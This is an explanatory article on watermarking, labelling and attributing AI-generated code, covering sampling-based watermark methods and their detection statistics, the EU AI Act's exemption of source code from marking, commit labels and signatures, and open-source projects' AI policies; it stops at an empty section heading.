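# Marking AI-generated code, tracing it to its training data, and filtering dangerous output

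## What marks, source citations and output filters can each show

A code-writing AI model is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can turn a request in ordinary language into software. Much of its training text is public code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual sources, including GitHub, where programmers store and share projects, and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

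Three measures apply to a code-generating model's output. A mark shows that a model wrote the code. It may be a label, which states this openly in a comment, the file's metadata or the commit message (the note saved with a change), or a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the code itself. A detector can test for the watermark if it has the key, the secret value that determines the pattern. An attribution names the training material that the code resembles or derives from. An output filter is a separate check that can withhold or stop the model's output.

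### How a model writes a function

Models write in tokens, each a word or part of one. Raschka (2026), in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, gives a small example: the words "The capital of Germany is" become five numbers, one per token, and from these the model computes a score for each token that might follow. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, set out the next step. If lₖ is the score of token k, its probability is

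pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Take a short Python function that averages the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def mean_positive(values):
    # average of the readings above zero
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
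            total += v
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else 0
```

Suppose the model has just finished the comment. It needs a name for the running sum, and the probabilities might be 40% for `total`, 30% for `result`, 20% for `acc` and 10% for `s`. (The numbers are invented.) A few lines later it has written `for v in values`, and a colon has a probability of 99%. Entropy measures how much real choice there is at a token:

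H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

H is about 1.85 bits for the name and about 0.08 bits for the colon, if a single alternative has the other 1% of the probability. The model can also choose the name freely only the first time it appears. `total` appears three times in the function, and the model has to repeat it the second and third times or the program breaks.

Real code is similarly predictable. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) tested three downloadable models on financial questions and coding tasks, and found that one token held at least half the probability in about 90% of next-token choices. *EARL* (2025) reports that, for models that write hardware descriptions, over 80% of tokens have an entropy below 0.15 and only a small minority are above 0.6.

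Yu and colleagues found higher average entropy in names and literal values than in keywords, operators and brackets, which fits the example. But *AdaDec* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined 46 Python problems that a model had got wrong and located the token where each answer diverged from a correct solution. Median entropy was 1.26 at these tokens and 0.03 at all other steps, and 87% of these tokens were at the start of a line, where the model might write `for` or `return`. Some free choices, such as whether to name a variable `total` or `result`, hardly matter, and a watermark can safely use them. Others decide what the program does, so watermarking them requires care.

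Code is more predictable than prose, so it leaves much less room for a watermark. Older work with simple statistical models found that the entropy of the programming language Java was 3 to 4 bits lower than that of English, which *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) translates as 8 to 16 times more predictable. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) concludes that grammar explains only part of the difference, and that people also choose to write code more repetitively than English. More recently, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code and also found it generally easier to predict than natural language, which they attribute to strict syntax, stock templates and common idioms. Of the seven programming languages compared in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters* (2025), Python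 was the least predictable and C# the most, so a watermark that works poorly in Python will probably work even less well in C#.

A watermark can be much harder to detect in code than in other text. *WaterMod* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, on a small model. It scored detection by how often a watermarked text ranked above a human one, so guessing would score 50%. The watermark scored 94% on news text and 67% on Python problems. The test always took the most probable token, which may well understate how the method performs with ordinary random sampling, but the lower score on code agrees with the entropy figures. Anthropic's Claude models carry a version of the same watermark, and the company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that code generally holds less of it than other text, and that comments are one place where it can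 go. The only comment in `mean_positive` is a single line, which anyone can delete without changing what the program does.

### Who wants to know what

The people who ask whether a model wrote some code are often open-source maintainers deciding which outside contributions to accept. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 project policies on AI and found that 48.8% require contributors to disclose its use and 14.9% forbid it for code. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content. Providers also want to protect their intellectual property and detect plagiarism or harmful use, according to *SWaRL* (2026). An investigator who finds a malicious program wants to know which model or version produced it. To show this, a watermark needs a payload, bits of information beyond its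 presence. Park and colleagues tested a 16-bit payload, enough for some 65,000 identifiers. Claude's watermark holds nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation.

Rights holders are the first people concerned with which training material the code comes from. In a lawsuit over GitHub's Copilot, programmers allege that GitHub and OpenAI failed to give proper attribution when the tool generated code. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes appeal judges asking in February 2026 where to draw the legal lines. The model's operator is the first concerned with whether to deliver the code, followed by whoever is about to run it.

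Among 42 projects that ban AI contributions, Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, found that 81% cite the burden on reviewers, 79% code quality, 57% doubts about copyright and licences, and 7% security. The two most common reasons concern whether a contribution is any good. A mark may help a maintainer decide what to read first, but neither a mark nor a list of sources can show whether the code is correct.

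Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If a detector finds a watermark in `mean_positive`, the pattern came from the key and the sampling, which have no connection to the training data, so it does not help settle the licence question. Anthropic also points out that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that it has no bearing on ownership. If a search finds the same nine lines in a public project, a person may have pasted them, a model may have reproduced them, or two programmers may have solved a simple problem in the obvious way. Neither a watermark nor a match shows whether code is safe, because this function is harmless whoever wrote it and a script that steals passwords is harmful even if every line is original.

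The rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, treat disclosure of AI use separately from legal responsibility. Under the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, a contribution should carry an "Assisted-by" label when an AI tool has helped with it. *AI Coding Assistants* also makes the human submitter responsible for licence compliance and forbids AI agents to sign the legal certification.

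### Where each measure sits, and who must cooperate

A model learns from the code in its training data and stores what it learned as numbers called weights. It uses those weights to generate text by sampling. Someone then saves the text to a file and may add it to a shared project. Marks, source citations and output filters each act at a particular point in this process and depend on whoever controls that point.

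| Measure | Point on the path | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset documentation | Before and during training | The developer, who must keep and share records |
| Influence estimation: how far particular training examples changed the output | After generation, looking back through the weights | The developer, for the training data and usually the weights |
| Watermark added while the model writes | Sampling | Whoever runs the model, plus a key holder willing to test |
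| Streaming filter: scores the text as the model writes it | Sampling | Whoever runs the model |
| Filter on finished code | Before someone saves or runs the file | The maker of the coding tool, or the recipient |
| Label | The saved file or commit | The contributor, and everyone who later handles the file |
| Source matching: searching existing code for similar passages | Any time after generation | Whoever holds a searchable collection of code |

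Attributing a model's output to its training data is hard because training turns text into weights, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weights do not link back to the text by default. Source matching avoids this problem by comparing the finished output with other text. An outsider can therefore do it, but a match shows resemblance without establishing whether the model learned from that particular file.

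### When anyone can download the weights

When developers publish a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines and control every step after training. The usual kind of watermark changes how the software around the weights draws each token, so a user can avoid it by running the same weights with other software. Users can leave out output filters in the same way. Hohensinner and colleagues treat these filters as a grey zone because a given system may or may not include them. A developer could try to train a pattern into the weights, but a user could train them further, which might remove it.

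Much of the research on watermarks depends on being able to change a model's scores or probabilities. Yu, Park and Tsur, with their colleagues, all ran their experiments on downloadable models, which allow such changes. Anyone else with the same files can run the model without adding the watermark.

Some measures still work when code has no watermark. Source matching needs only the text, a project can filter the code it receives, and an honest contributor can add a label. But a missing watermark doesn't show where a file came from. The detector gives the same result whether the file came from a person, a downloaded model, or a provider that uses a different key.

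### Error rates, thresholds and base rates

Watermark detectors and most filters produce a score. When the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector reports a mark or the filter stops the output. The true positive rate is the share of cases that should be flagged that the system does flag. The false positive rate is the share of cases that should not be flagged that it flags anyway. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the cases it should flag. Watermark designers commonly choose the false positive rate first and derive the threshold from it. Yu and colleagues, for instance, report detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

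One per cent sounds small. Whether it is small depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything checked. If b is the base rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = T·b / (T·b + F·(1 − b))

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many files carry the watermark. A detector might flag 90% of watermarked files and 1% of the others. If 3,000 of 10,000 files carry the watermark, it flags 2,700 of those and 70 of the rest, so about 97% of its flags are correct. If only 100 carry it, the same detector flags 90 of those and 99 of the rest, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

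The base rates relevant to these measures differ greatly. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of all GitHub projects, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents by early 2026. A project that uses an agent may still contain mostly human code, so these figures don't give the share of files written by AI, but AI-written code is no longer rare. Dangerous output presumably is rare for most services, so most interventions by a filter with a 1% false positive rate could be on harmless work.

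The true positive rate can also be misleading, because researchers measure it on watermarked files, while a maintainer wants to find all AI-written files. If half of the AI-written files reaching a project come from models without this watermark, a detector that catches 90% of watermarked files catches only 45% of the AI-written ones. Better statistics cannot help it find the unwatermarked half, because those files contain no signal to detect.

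### Losing a mark by accident and on purpose

Many marks disappear by accident. An automatic formatter changes spacing and line breaks, which destroys a pattern stored in the layout and can disturb one stored in the tokens. A programmer who copies only the loop from `mean_positive` takes four lines with almost no free choices, and Anthropic notes that detection works poorly on small samples. A label in a commit message stays behind when the code moves to another project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark when a user changes the settings that control sampling randomness.

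Someone trying to remove a watermark makes many of the same edits as a programmer doing routine work. Renaming a variable, for example, is a meaning-preserving change, which means it doesn't alter what the program does. A programmer may do it to follow a house style or to disguise where the code came from. Anthropic expects some of its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Labels are much easier to remove, and people may remove them without intending to deceive anyone. In a July 2026 discussion of a proposed change to the kernel's rules, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, objected that naming specific models gives software companies free advertising and adds little useful information. Another participant reported that at least one maintainer already strips the "Assisted-by" labels before applying contributions.

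A detector's only input is the edited file, so it cannot distinguish accidental loss of a mark from deliberate removal. Testers can measure the rate of accidental loss by running ordinary tools on marked code and making ordinary edits to it. But someone who wants to remove the mark can keep editing, and if they have access to the detector, they can check whether they have succeeded. A survival rate measured on formatted code therefore does not show how well the mark withstands deliberate removal.

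## Deciding what must be marked and attaching an open label

Under Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer generative AI systems must mark the audio, images, video and text those systems produce. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, takes the view that this duty does not cover code, even though code is text. Marking AI-written code is therefore largely voluntary in Europe, and most of the labels now in use come from programmers and open-source projects.

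### What Article 50(2) asks of providers

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain that this applies even if the system is free. A provider outside the EU also has the duty if people use its system's output in the EU.

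Providers must mark content so that software can find and extract the mark without human help, and they must ensure that people who come across the content have a way to check it. The law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, exempts systems that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, as well as certain law enforcement uses.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. That period is now over, as Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) noted. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized firms, whichever is lower). Nobody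 has to go back and mark content from before 2 August.

### Why source code falls outside the duty

The guidelines define text as characters or numbers in a particular sequence that humans can read and understand. The function `mean_positive` meets that definition, but paragraph 68 excludes source code. It also excludes messages that pass only between machines, intermediate material in industrial production, and very short outputs such as single words.

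The definition of source code is broad, covering "content written in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language" that is meant for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. Paragraph 68 also lists software libraries, development kits, database queries, schemas, machine-readable specifications, the files that set up cloud servers, and configuration in the YAML and JSON formats.

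It is less clear whether the exemption covers comments. Paragraph 68 says it "may" extend to comments in ordinary language and other explanatory material, but only if they are integral to the code. The one-line comment in `mean_positive` surely qualifies. A 3,000-word essay that a model writes between comment marks at a user's request probably doesn't, because it is unrelated to the program around it.

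According to the Commission (paragraph 67), the marking duty exists so that people can tell AI-generated content from other content, which should reduce deception, manipulation and fraud. The duty does not target content that is unrelated to this aim and that people cannot perceive, or that is not meant for them to interpret, verify or act on.

The first part of this argument suits code much better than the second. A function that averages numbers is unlikely to mislead the public, but programmers do interpret code, verify it and act on it, particularly during code review. Many maintainers ask contributors to disclose AI use, so they evidently want the information. The guidelines themselves list rights holders among those who benefit from marking. The exemption makes more sense as a judgement about which harms this law should address than as a claim that people have no use for a mark on code.

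Technical difficulty may also have played a part, although paragraph 67 does not mention it. In December 2025, in the first draft of the accompanying Code of Practice, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the European Commission treated software code as a type of AI-generated text and asked for advice on feasible ways to mark it. It listed code next to "other challenging kinds of content", such as very short texts. By May 2026 its draft guidelines, *Bozza linee guida Commissione UE sugli obblighi di trasparenza dell'AI Act* (2026), excluded code with only the words "Source code". The final version in July added the definition and the sentence on comments.

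The exemption is not final, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. It removes the duty to mark code, but providers may still do so, as Anthropic does by extending Claude's text watermark to programs.

### READMEs, docstrings, configuration files and chat answers

Software projects contain much that is partly code and partly prose. Paragraph 68 explicitly classifies one common case, a JSON file that sets a program's options, as source code. But if a shop has a model write 500 product descriptions and stores them in JSON for its website to display, customers will read them, and the file format seems a poor reason to leave them unmarked.

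A docstring is a description that a Python programmer puts at the top of a function. Python keeps it in the running program, so the case for treating it as an integral part of the code is even stronger than for an ordinary comment. However, documentation tools routinely copy docstrings onto web pages. These tools generate nothing new, and the guidelines exclude systems that merely reproduce or arrange existing content. A page of AI-written documentation could therefore be published without a mark, even though the same text would probably need one if an AI wrote it directly for the page.

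The README, which introduces a software project and explains what the program does and how to install it, is harder to classify. People read it, it is a separate file, and the program runs without it, which suggests that it is ordinary text. But programmers usually write READMEs in Markdown, a markup language that a computer interprets to display headings and links. Taken literally, the definition of source code would cover any Markdown document, including a political essay.

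Web pages raise the same problem. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules, the Code of Practice includes text inside HTML files among the content that providers should mark, yet HTML is also a markup language. The most sensible reading is probably that the formatting instructions are code and the prose that readers see is text. If so, a provider has to mark a README that its model writes from scratch. It need not mark one that the model only spell-checks or translates, since the final guidelines count both as minor changes. (The May draft had put translations among the changes that require a mark.)

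A chat answer may contain two paragraphs of explanation, written for a person to read, and forty lines of Python, which are exempt. The Code of Practice requires no watermark on text of under 200 tokens, because current methods do not work on it. If only the explanation counts towards the 200 tokens, a long program with a brief explanation might need no watermark. A provider that adds its watermark during sampling may find it easier to mark the whole answer than to work out where the code begins and ends.

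Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a user's behalf, produce all of these at once. The guidelines exclude an agent's intermediate reasoning and actions such as web requests, and the files it edits are mostly source code. That leaves the prose it writes for people, such as a final report to the user or a long description of a proposed change.

### The four quality requirements and the Code of Practice

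Where the duty does apply, the provider's marking and detection must meet four requirements, which the guidelines define roughly as follows:

- Effective: the provider can detect its own marks, and people can use the result to tell its AI-generated content from other content.
- Reliable: detection is accurate in normal conditions, across the different kinds of content the system produces.
- Robust: detection stays accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
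- Interoperable: marking and detection work across different systems and providers, whichever techniques each provider uses.

Providers must meet these requirements only as far as technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. They do not have to adopt methods that are still experimental. None of the four definitions includes an error rate, so a provider cannot tell from them whether, for instance, one false alarm in a hundred is acceptable.

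The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is more specific about methods. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) summarises its main demands. Most content needs at least two marks: an imperceptible watermark and, where the file format allows, digitally signed metadata with a time stamp. Free-form text such as a chat answer has nowhere to put metadata, so it carries only the watermark. Detection must generally be free, and providers must make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. Orrick adds that because detection is less reliable for free-form text, providers may for now restrict it to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and public authorities. Open-source maintainers might not qualify as verified experts.

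Signing the Code is voluntary, but it makes compliance easier to show. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow its measures. Other providers must explain how their own methods satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may receive more requests for information. Wilson Sonsini says signatories enjoy a presumption of compliance, while Orrick cautions that signing is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

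Before the guidelines became final, BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), from four trade associations, argued that text watermarking is immature and that using the Code as a benchmark would make it compulsory in practice. It also pointed out that a company building on someone else's model cannot add a text watermark without access to the software that runs the model. Many makers of coding tools are in this position because their products rely on other companies' models. The final guidelines let them use the model provider's mark, but they remain responsible for showing that it complies. The guidelines also kept the suggestion that non-signatories compare their methods with the Code, so the associations' worry about a voluntary benchmark had some basis.

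The person who submits AI-written code to a project has no labelling duty under Article 50 either. Article 50(4) requires professional users of AI to disclose deepfakes and text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, and a bug fix falls into neither category. Article 53 concerns summaries of a model's training data, not its output. A project that wants to know whether a contribution is AI-generated therefore has to ask the contributor.

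### Labels in commits and files

The commonest place to answer is the commit message. Git, the software most projects use to track changes, lets a programmer end the message with lines that each consist of a name, a colon and a value. For `mean_positive` the message might be:

```
Add mean_positive helper

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-2
Signed-off-by: Ada Programmer <ada@example.org>
```

The first of these two lines names the AI tool. The second is ordinary typed text and involves no cryptography, despite its name. By adding it, Ada accepts the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Some tools add a label themselves. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line naming Claude as co-author, but the user can turn this off.

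A commit label takes almost no effort to add and gives a reviewer the information at the right moment, but it is easy to lose. Maintainers often combine several commits into one and rewrite the message, and the downloadable archive of a release usually leaves out the commit history. Ada can also leave the label out or name a model she never used. Neither takes any skill, and Git will accept whatever author name and email address she enters.

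A comment at the top of a file stays with the code longer than a commit label does. It survives when someone copies the whole file to another project, and automatic formatters normally leave it in place. But it can become outdated. After a year of human edits, "generated by AI" may apply to only three functions out of twenty. The comment is also lost when someone copies just one of those functions, and tools that compress code for the web often strip comments. It is as easy to forge as a commit label.

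A software bill of materials lists the components in a whole software product, usually with their versions, suppliers and licences, so that a company can quickly find out whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both can describe AI models that ship as part of a product. They also have room for a separate note that a model wrote some of the code, and SPDX can attach one to a range of lines in a file. But companies generally produce these lists automatically from package records, which don't show who or what wrote a function. Unless someone records the AI's involvement earlier and passes it on, the next automatic run will omit it.

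### What a signature proves

Digital signatures make labels harder to forge. C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies them to file metadata. The tool that creates a file computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its exact bytes. It then uses a private key to sign the hash together with one or more statements, such as that a generative model created the content. A certificate links that key to an organisation. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature.

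Photographs and PDFs can hold this information inside the file. An ordinary source file has no separate place for metadata, so the simplest option is to keep the signed record in a second file, which people can easily forget to copy. Code also changes far more often than a published photograph. If Ada's formatter alters a single space in `mean_positive`, the hash no longer matches. The check then shows that the file differs from the one the tool signed, but not whether one space or the entire function changed.

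Git can also add a signature that covers the project's files, the author's name and the commit message, so deleting the "Assisted-by" line from a signed commit invalidates the signature. However, anyone can make a new commit without the line. Changes are routinely recommitted in projects such as the Linux kernel, where contributors send them by email and the maintainer who applies them creates a new commit.

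A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed these exact bytes and this exact statement, but not that the statement is true. Ada can have a model write the whole function, omit the label and sign the commit, and the signature will still be valid. Her signature shows that she takes responsibility for the commit, which may be what a project cares about most, but it is not evidence of how she produced the code.

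The value of a signature therefore depends heavily on who signs. When the company that runs a model signs a statement that the model produced a file, it is in a position to know this, and an outsider would have to steal its key to forge the statement. This makes the signed statement much better evidence than a typed label. But the user can discard the signed record and keep the code, and an unsigned file may have come from anywhere.

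### What open-source projects ask for

Projects that receive outside contributions have set quite different rules. The table gives the rules of five large projects, and any date shown is when the project adopted its rule.

| Project | Rule on AI-written code | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed; an "Assisted-by" line should name the tool, and only a human may sign off | A person must answer for the code and its licence |
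| Fedora, a Linux distribution (2025) | Allowed; contributors must disclose it when a significant part comes unchanged from a tool | Contributors stay accountable, and the project can learn how AI affects its work |
| LLVM, a set of compiler tools (2026) | Allowed if a human has reviewed it; contributors should label substantial AI-generated content | Reviewers' time is scarce |
| QEMU, which emulates computer hardware (2025) | Declined | Contributors may be unable to certify the code's origin and licence |
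| Gentoo, a Linux distribution (2024) | Forbidden | Copyright, quality and ethical concerns |

The kernel and QEMU both rely on the Developer Certificate of Origin, but they handle uncertainty about AI output differently. The kernel makes the human submitter responsible for the output. QEMU's policy is based on doubt that a submitter can honestly make the certification while the legal status of AI output remains unsettled. The projects agree on what Ada's "Signed-off-by" line means but disagree about whether she knows enough to write it.

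A ban can also leave room for some uses of AI. QEMU's contributors may use AI for research or debugging as long as none of its output goes into their contribution. Gentoo's rule covers only contributions to Gentoo itself, so the distribution can still include programs whose own developers used AI.

Bans and disclosure rules both depend on honesty, because a reviewer at either QEMU or Fedora who receives an unlabelled patch has no mark to test. But disclosing AI use should do a contributor little harm at Fedora, whereas at QEMU it means rejection. A ban may well keep out conscientious contributors who use AI while letting through those who say nothing. It could still be worthwhile if it discourages enough low-quality submissions, and it gives maintainers a simple reason to refuse them. A disclosure rule has a milder form of the same problem when contributors expect reviewers to distrust labelled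 code.

It is hard to establish how often people disclose AI use. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched commit messages, code comments and documentation in a sample of more than 250,000 GitHub repositories for explicit statements that a developer had used generative AI. They found 1,292 such statements in 156 repositories, which is less than 0.1% of the sample. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because agents spread quickly between the two counts and a project can adopt an agent without any developer disclosing it.

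Neither figure gives the disclosure rate, which is the share of AI-assisted contributions that carry a label. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how many contributions involved AI, including unlabelled ones. Counts of agent use often rely on traces that the tools leave by default, such as co-author lines and configuration files, so they miss some of the users who turn labels off. Researchers could survey programmers, but those who conceal AI use from a maintainer may not admit it to a researcher.

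## Embedding a watermark while code is generated

Whoever runs a model controls how its software draws each token, and can hide a pattern in those draws. There are two main ways to do it. The provider can raise the probability of a set of tokens that a secret key selects. Or it can keep the model's probabilities and replace the random numbers behind the draw with numbers that look random but that a key holder can calculate again later. Both work only where the model has a real choice, so most research on marking code is about making good use of the few places that code offers. (A company that cannot change the sampling step has to mark finished code instead.)

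### Raising the probability of green tokens

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the first approach in 2023, and researchers still compare new methods with it. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It runs the previous token and the key through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random.
2. It uses this number to shuffle the vocabulary, then puts a fixed share γ of the tokens (often half) on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" list.
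3. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token in the usual way.

Adding δ to a score multiplies the token's weight in the draw by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. In the example function `mean_positive`, the model could name its running sum `total` (40%), `result` (30%), `acc` (20%) or `s` (10%). Suppose `result` and `s` are green. Their combined chance rises from 40% to

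0.4 × 7.4 / (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.6) ≈ 83%

and the program works just as well.

Watermarking the colon after `for v in values` is riskier. The colon has a probability of 99%, and if it is red while its only alternative is green, the alternative's probability rises from 1% to about 7%. If the alternative breaks the grammar, the whole program fails to run. Other red and green assignments are often less harmful, but averaged over all assignments, the alternative still appears about 2.3% of the time instead of 1%. A smaller δ is safer. With δ at 0.5, the alternative's probability never exceeds about 1.6%, but the probability of choosing a green name rises only from 40% to 52%, which gives a detector much less signal.

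### Counting the green tokens

Anyone with the key can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens in a file are on it. The standard test is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the test, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Unmarked code has no connection to the lists, so about γT of its tokens will be green by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z shows how many standard deviations the file is above chance. A threshold of about 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% if the tokens are independent. For code this is only roughly true, because code repeats itself and a repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time.

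Take a program of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5. Only 40 of the tokens are free choices, and thanks to the watermark 80% of those, or 32, are green. At the other 160 the model had no real choice, so about 80 are green by chance. Testing all 200 tokens gives

z = (112 − 100) / √50 ≈ 1.7

which is below the threshold. About one unmarked program in 20 would score as high. If the detector tests only the 40 free choices,

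z = (32 − 20) / √10 ≈ 3.8

and only about one unmarked program in 10,000 would score as high.

The watermark is the same in both cases, with 12 more green tokens than chance would produce. The 160 forced tokens add noise but no signal. If every token were tested, the program would have to be five times as long to reach 3.8.

Many programs are much shorter than 200 tokens. In *Who Wrote this Code?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that human-written solutions to three common sets of Python problems averaged 57 tokens. If a fifth of the tokens in a 57-token program were free choices and 80% of those were green, even the selective test would give a z of only about 2.0.

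### Changing only the random numbers

The second approach leaves the model's probabilities alone. One version, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed, uses a standard piece of statistics called the Gumbel-max trick. Tsur and colleagues set out the rule. From the key and the preceding tokens, the software calculates a number rₖ between 0 and 1 for every token k in the vocabulary. It then writes the token with the largest value of

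ln pₖ − ln(−ln rₖ)

where pₖ is the token's probability. Suppose the numbers for `total`, `result`, `acc` and `s` are 0.35, 0.62, 0.91 and 0.48. The formula gives −0.96, −0.47, 0.75 and −1.99, so the software writes `acc`, which had a probability of only 20% but drew a high number. With truly random numbers, this rule would choose each token exactly as often as its probability requires. An observer without the key therefore sees `acc` about a fifth of the time across many different contexts, as before.

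The detector recalculates the numbers and checks whether the tokens in the file tend to have high ones. The numbers average 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text, because a high number makes a token more likely to be chosen. But a colon with a probability of 99% is chosen almost regardless of its number, so it provides almost no evidence of a watermark.

Raschka explains the idea with a short passage about the weather. It has seven places where either of two words would fit, which makes 128 possible versions. A watermark uses the key to choose the version, which ordinary sampling would pick at random. Raschka says that for Claude, the software derives the random seed from the key and the four previous words. The model stays the same, so the provider does not have to retrain it.

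Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. It draws two candidates for a one-round tournament, four for two rounds and eight for three. For each round, it uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign a new 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The candidates meet in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to the next round, and the software writes the last token left. To detect the mark, a key holder recalculates the 0s and 1s for every token in the file and averages them across all rounds. The average is about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

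Thirty rounds would take more than a billion candidates, so the software directly calculates how each round changes the probabilities. If q is the combined probability of all tokens with a 1, a round multiplies the probability of each of those tokens by 2 − q and the probability of every other token by 1 − q. If `result` and `s` are the only tokens with a 1, their combined probability rises from 40% to 64%. At the colon, the rival's probability rises from 1% to about 2% if it alone has a 1, and falls to 0.01% if the colon alone has one. If both have the same value, the probabilities don't change. The rival's average probability over all four cases is 1%, the same as the model's original probability, whereas the green list with δ = 2 raised the average to 2.3%.

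Researchers call such watermarks distortion-free, a term that describes the average over many keys or contexts. A provider normally uses one key, so the same preceding tokens always produce the same numbers, and answers to a repeated question may vary less than they would without the watermark.

Leaving the probabilities alone protects the program but can make the watermark too weak to detect. Lee and colleagues tested EXP-edit, another distortion-free method, with StarCoder, an open coding model. They measured the pass rate, the share of problems where a single attempt passes all the tests, and AUROC, the chance that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one (0.5 is guessing). On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, StarCoder passed 33.4% without a watermark and 33.6% with EXP-edit, but the AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. More random sampling raised the AUROC to 0.733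 but lowered the pass rate to 19.3%. Unmarked programs did no better at that setting, so the watermark did not cause the drop.

### Marking only the uncertain tokens

The green list has the opposite problem. In one HumanEval answer that Lee and colleagues examined, the model had written `return`, and its most probable next token was `sum`, which was correct. But `sum` was on the red list and `mean` was on the green list, so the model wrote `mean` and the program failed.

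Their remedy, SWEET, is an early one, but researchers still build on it or argue against it. The software calculates the entropy at each token and adds δ to the green tokens only if the entropy is above a chosen level, so it doesn't interfere with a low-entropy token such as the colon. The detector applies the same rule and runs the z-test only on the high-entropy tokens, as in the second calculation for the 200-token program.

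If the entropy threshold is too low, the test still includes forced tokens, and if it is too high, too few tokens remain to detect the watermark. Lee and colleagues prove that skipping low-entropy tokens raises the guaranteed minimum z-score, as long as the test does not skip too many.

The table compares StarCoder's pass rates on three sets of Python problems. For each watermark, Lee and colleagues chose the setting with the highest pass rate among those with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The brackets show the true positive rate at a false positive rate below 5%.

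| Problems | No watermark | Green list | SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 25.3% (65%) | 32.6% (84%) |
| MBPP, short beginner exercises | 37.8% | 24.2% (72%) | 33.2% (55%) |
| DS-1000, data science tasks | 26.3% | 8.6% (79%) | 18.8% (65%) |

On HumanEval, SWEET loses almost no working programs and finds more of the marked programs than the plain green list does. On the data science tasks, it loses more than a quarter of the working programs, while the plain green list loses two thirds. Detectors that look for an AI writing style instead of a watermark performed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.61 on the same three sets.

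SWEET's detector has to run a language model over the code to estimate the entropy at every token. Lee and colleagues found that a smaller model can do this and that the detector does not need the user's original prompt, but it is still slower than a detector that only counts tokens.

### Leaving the syntax alone

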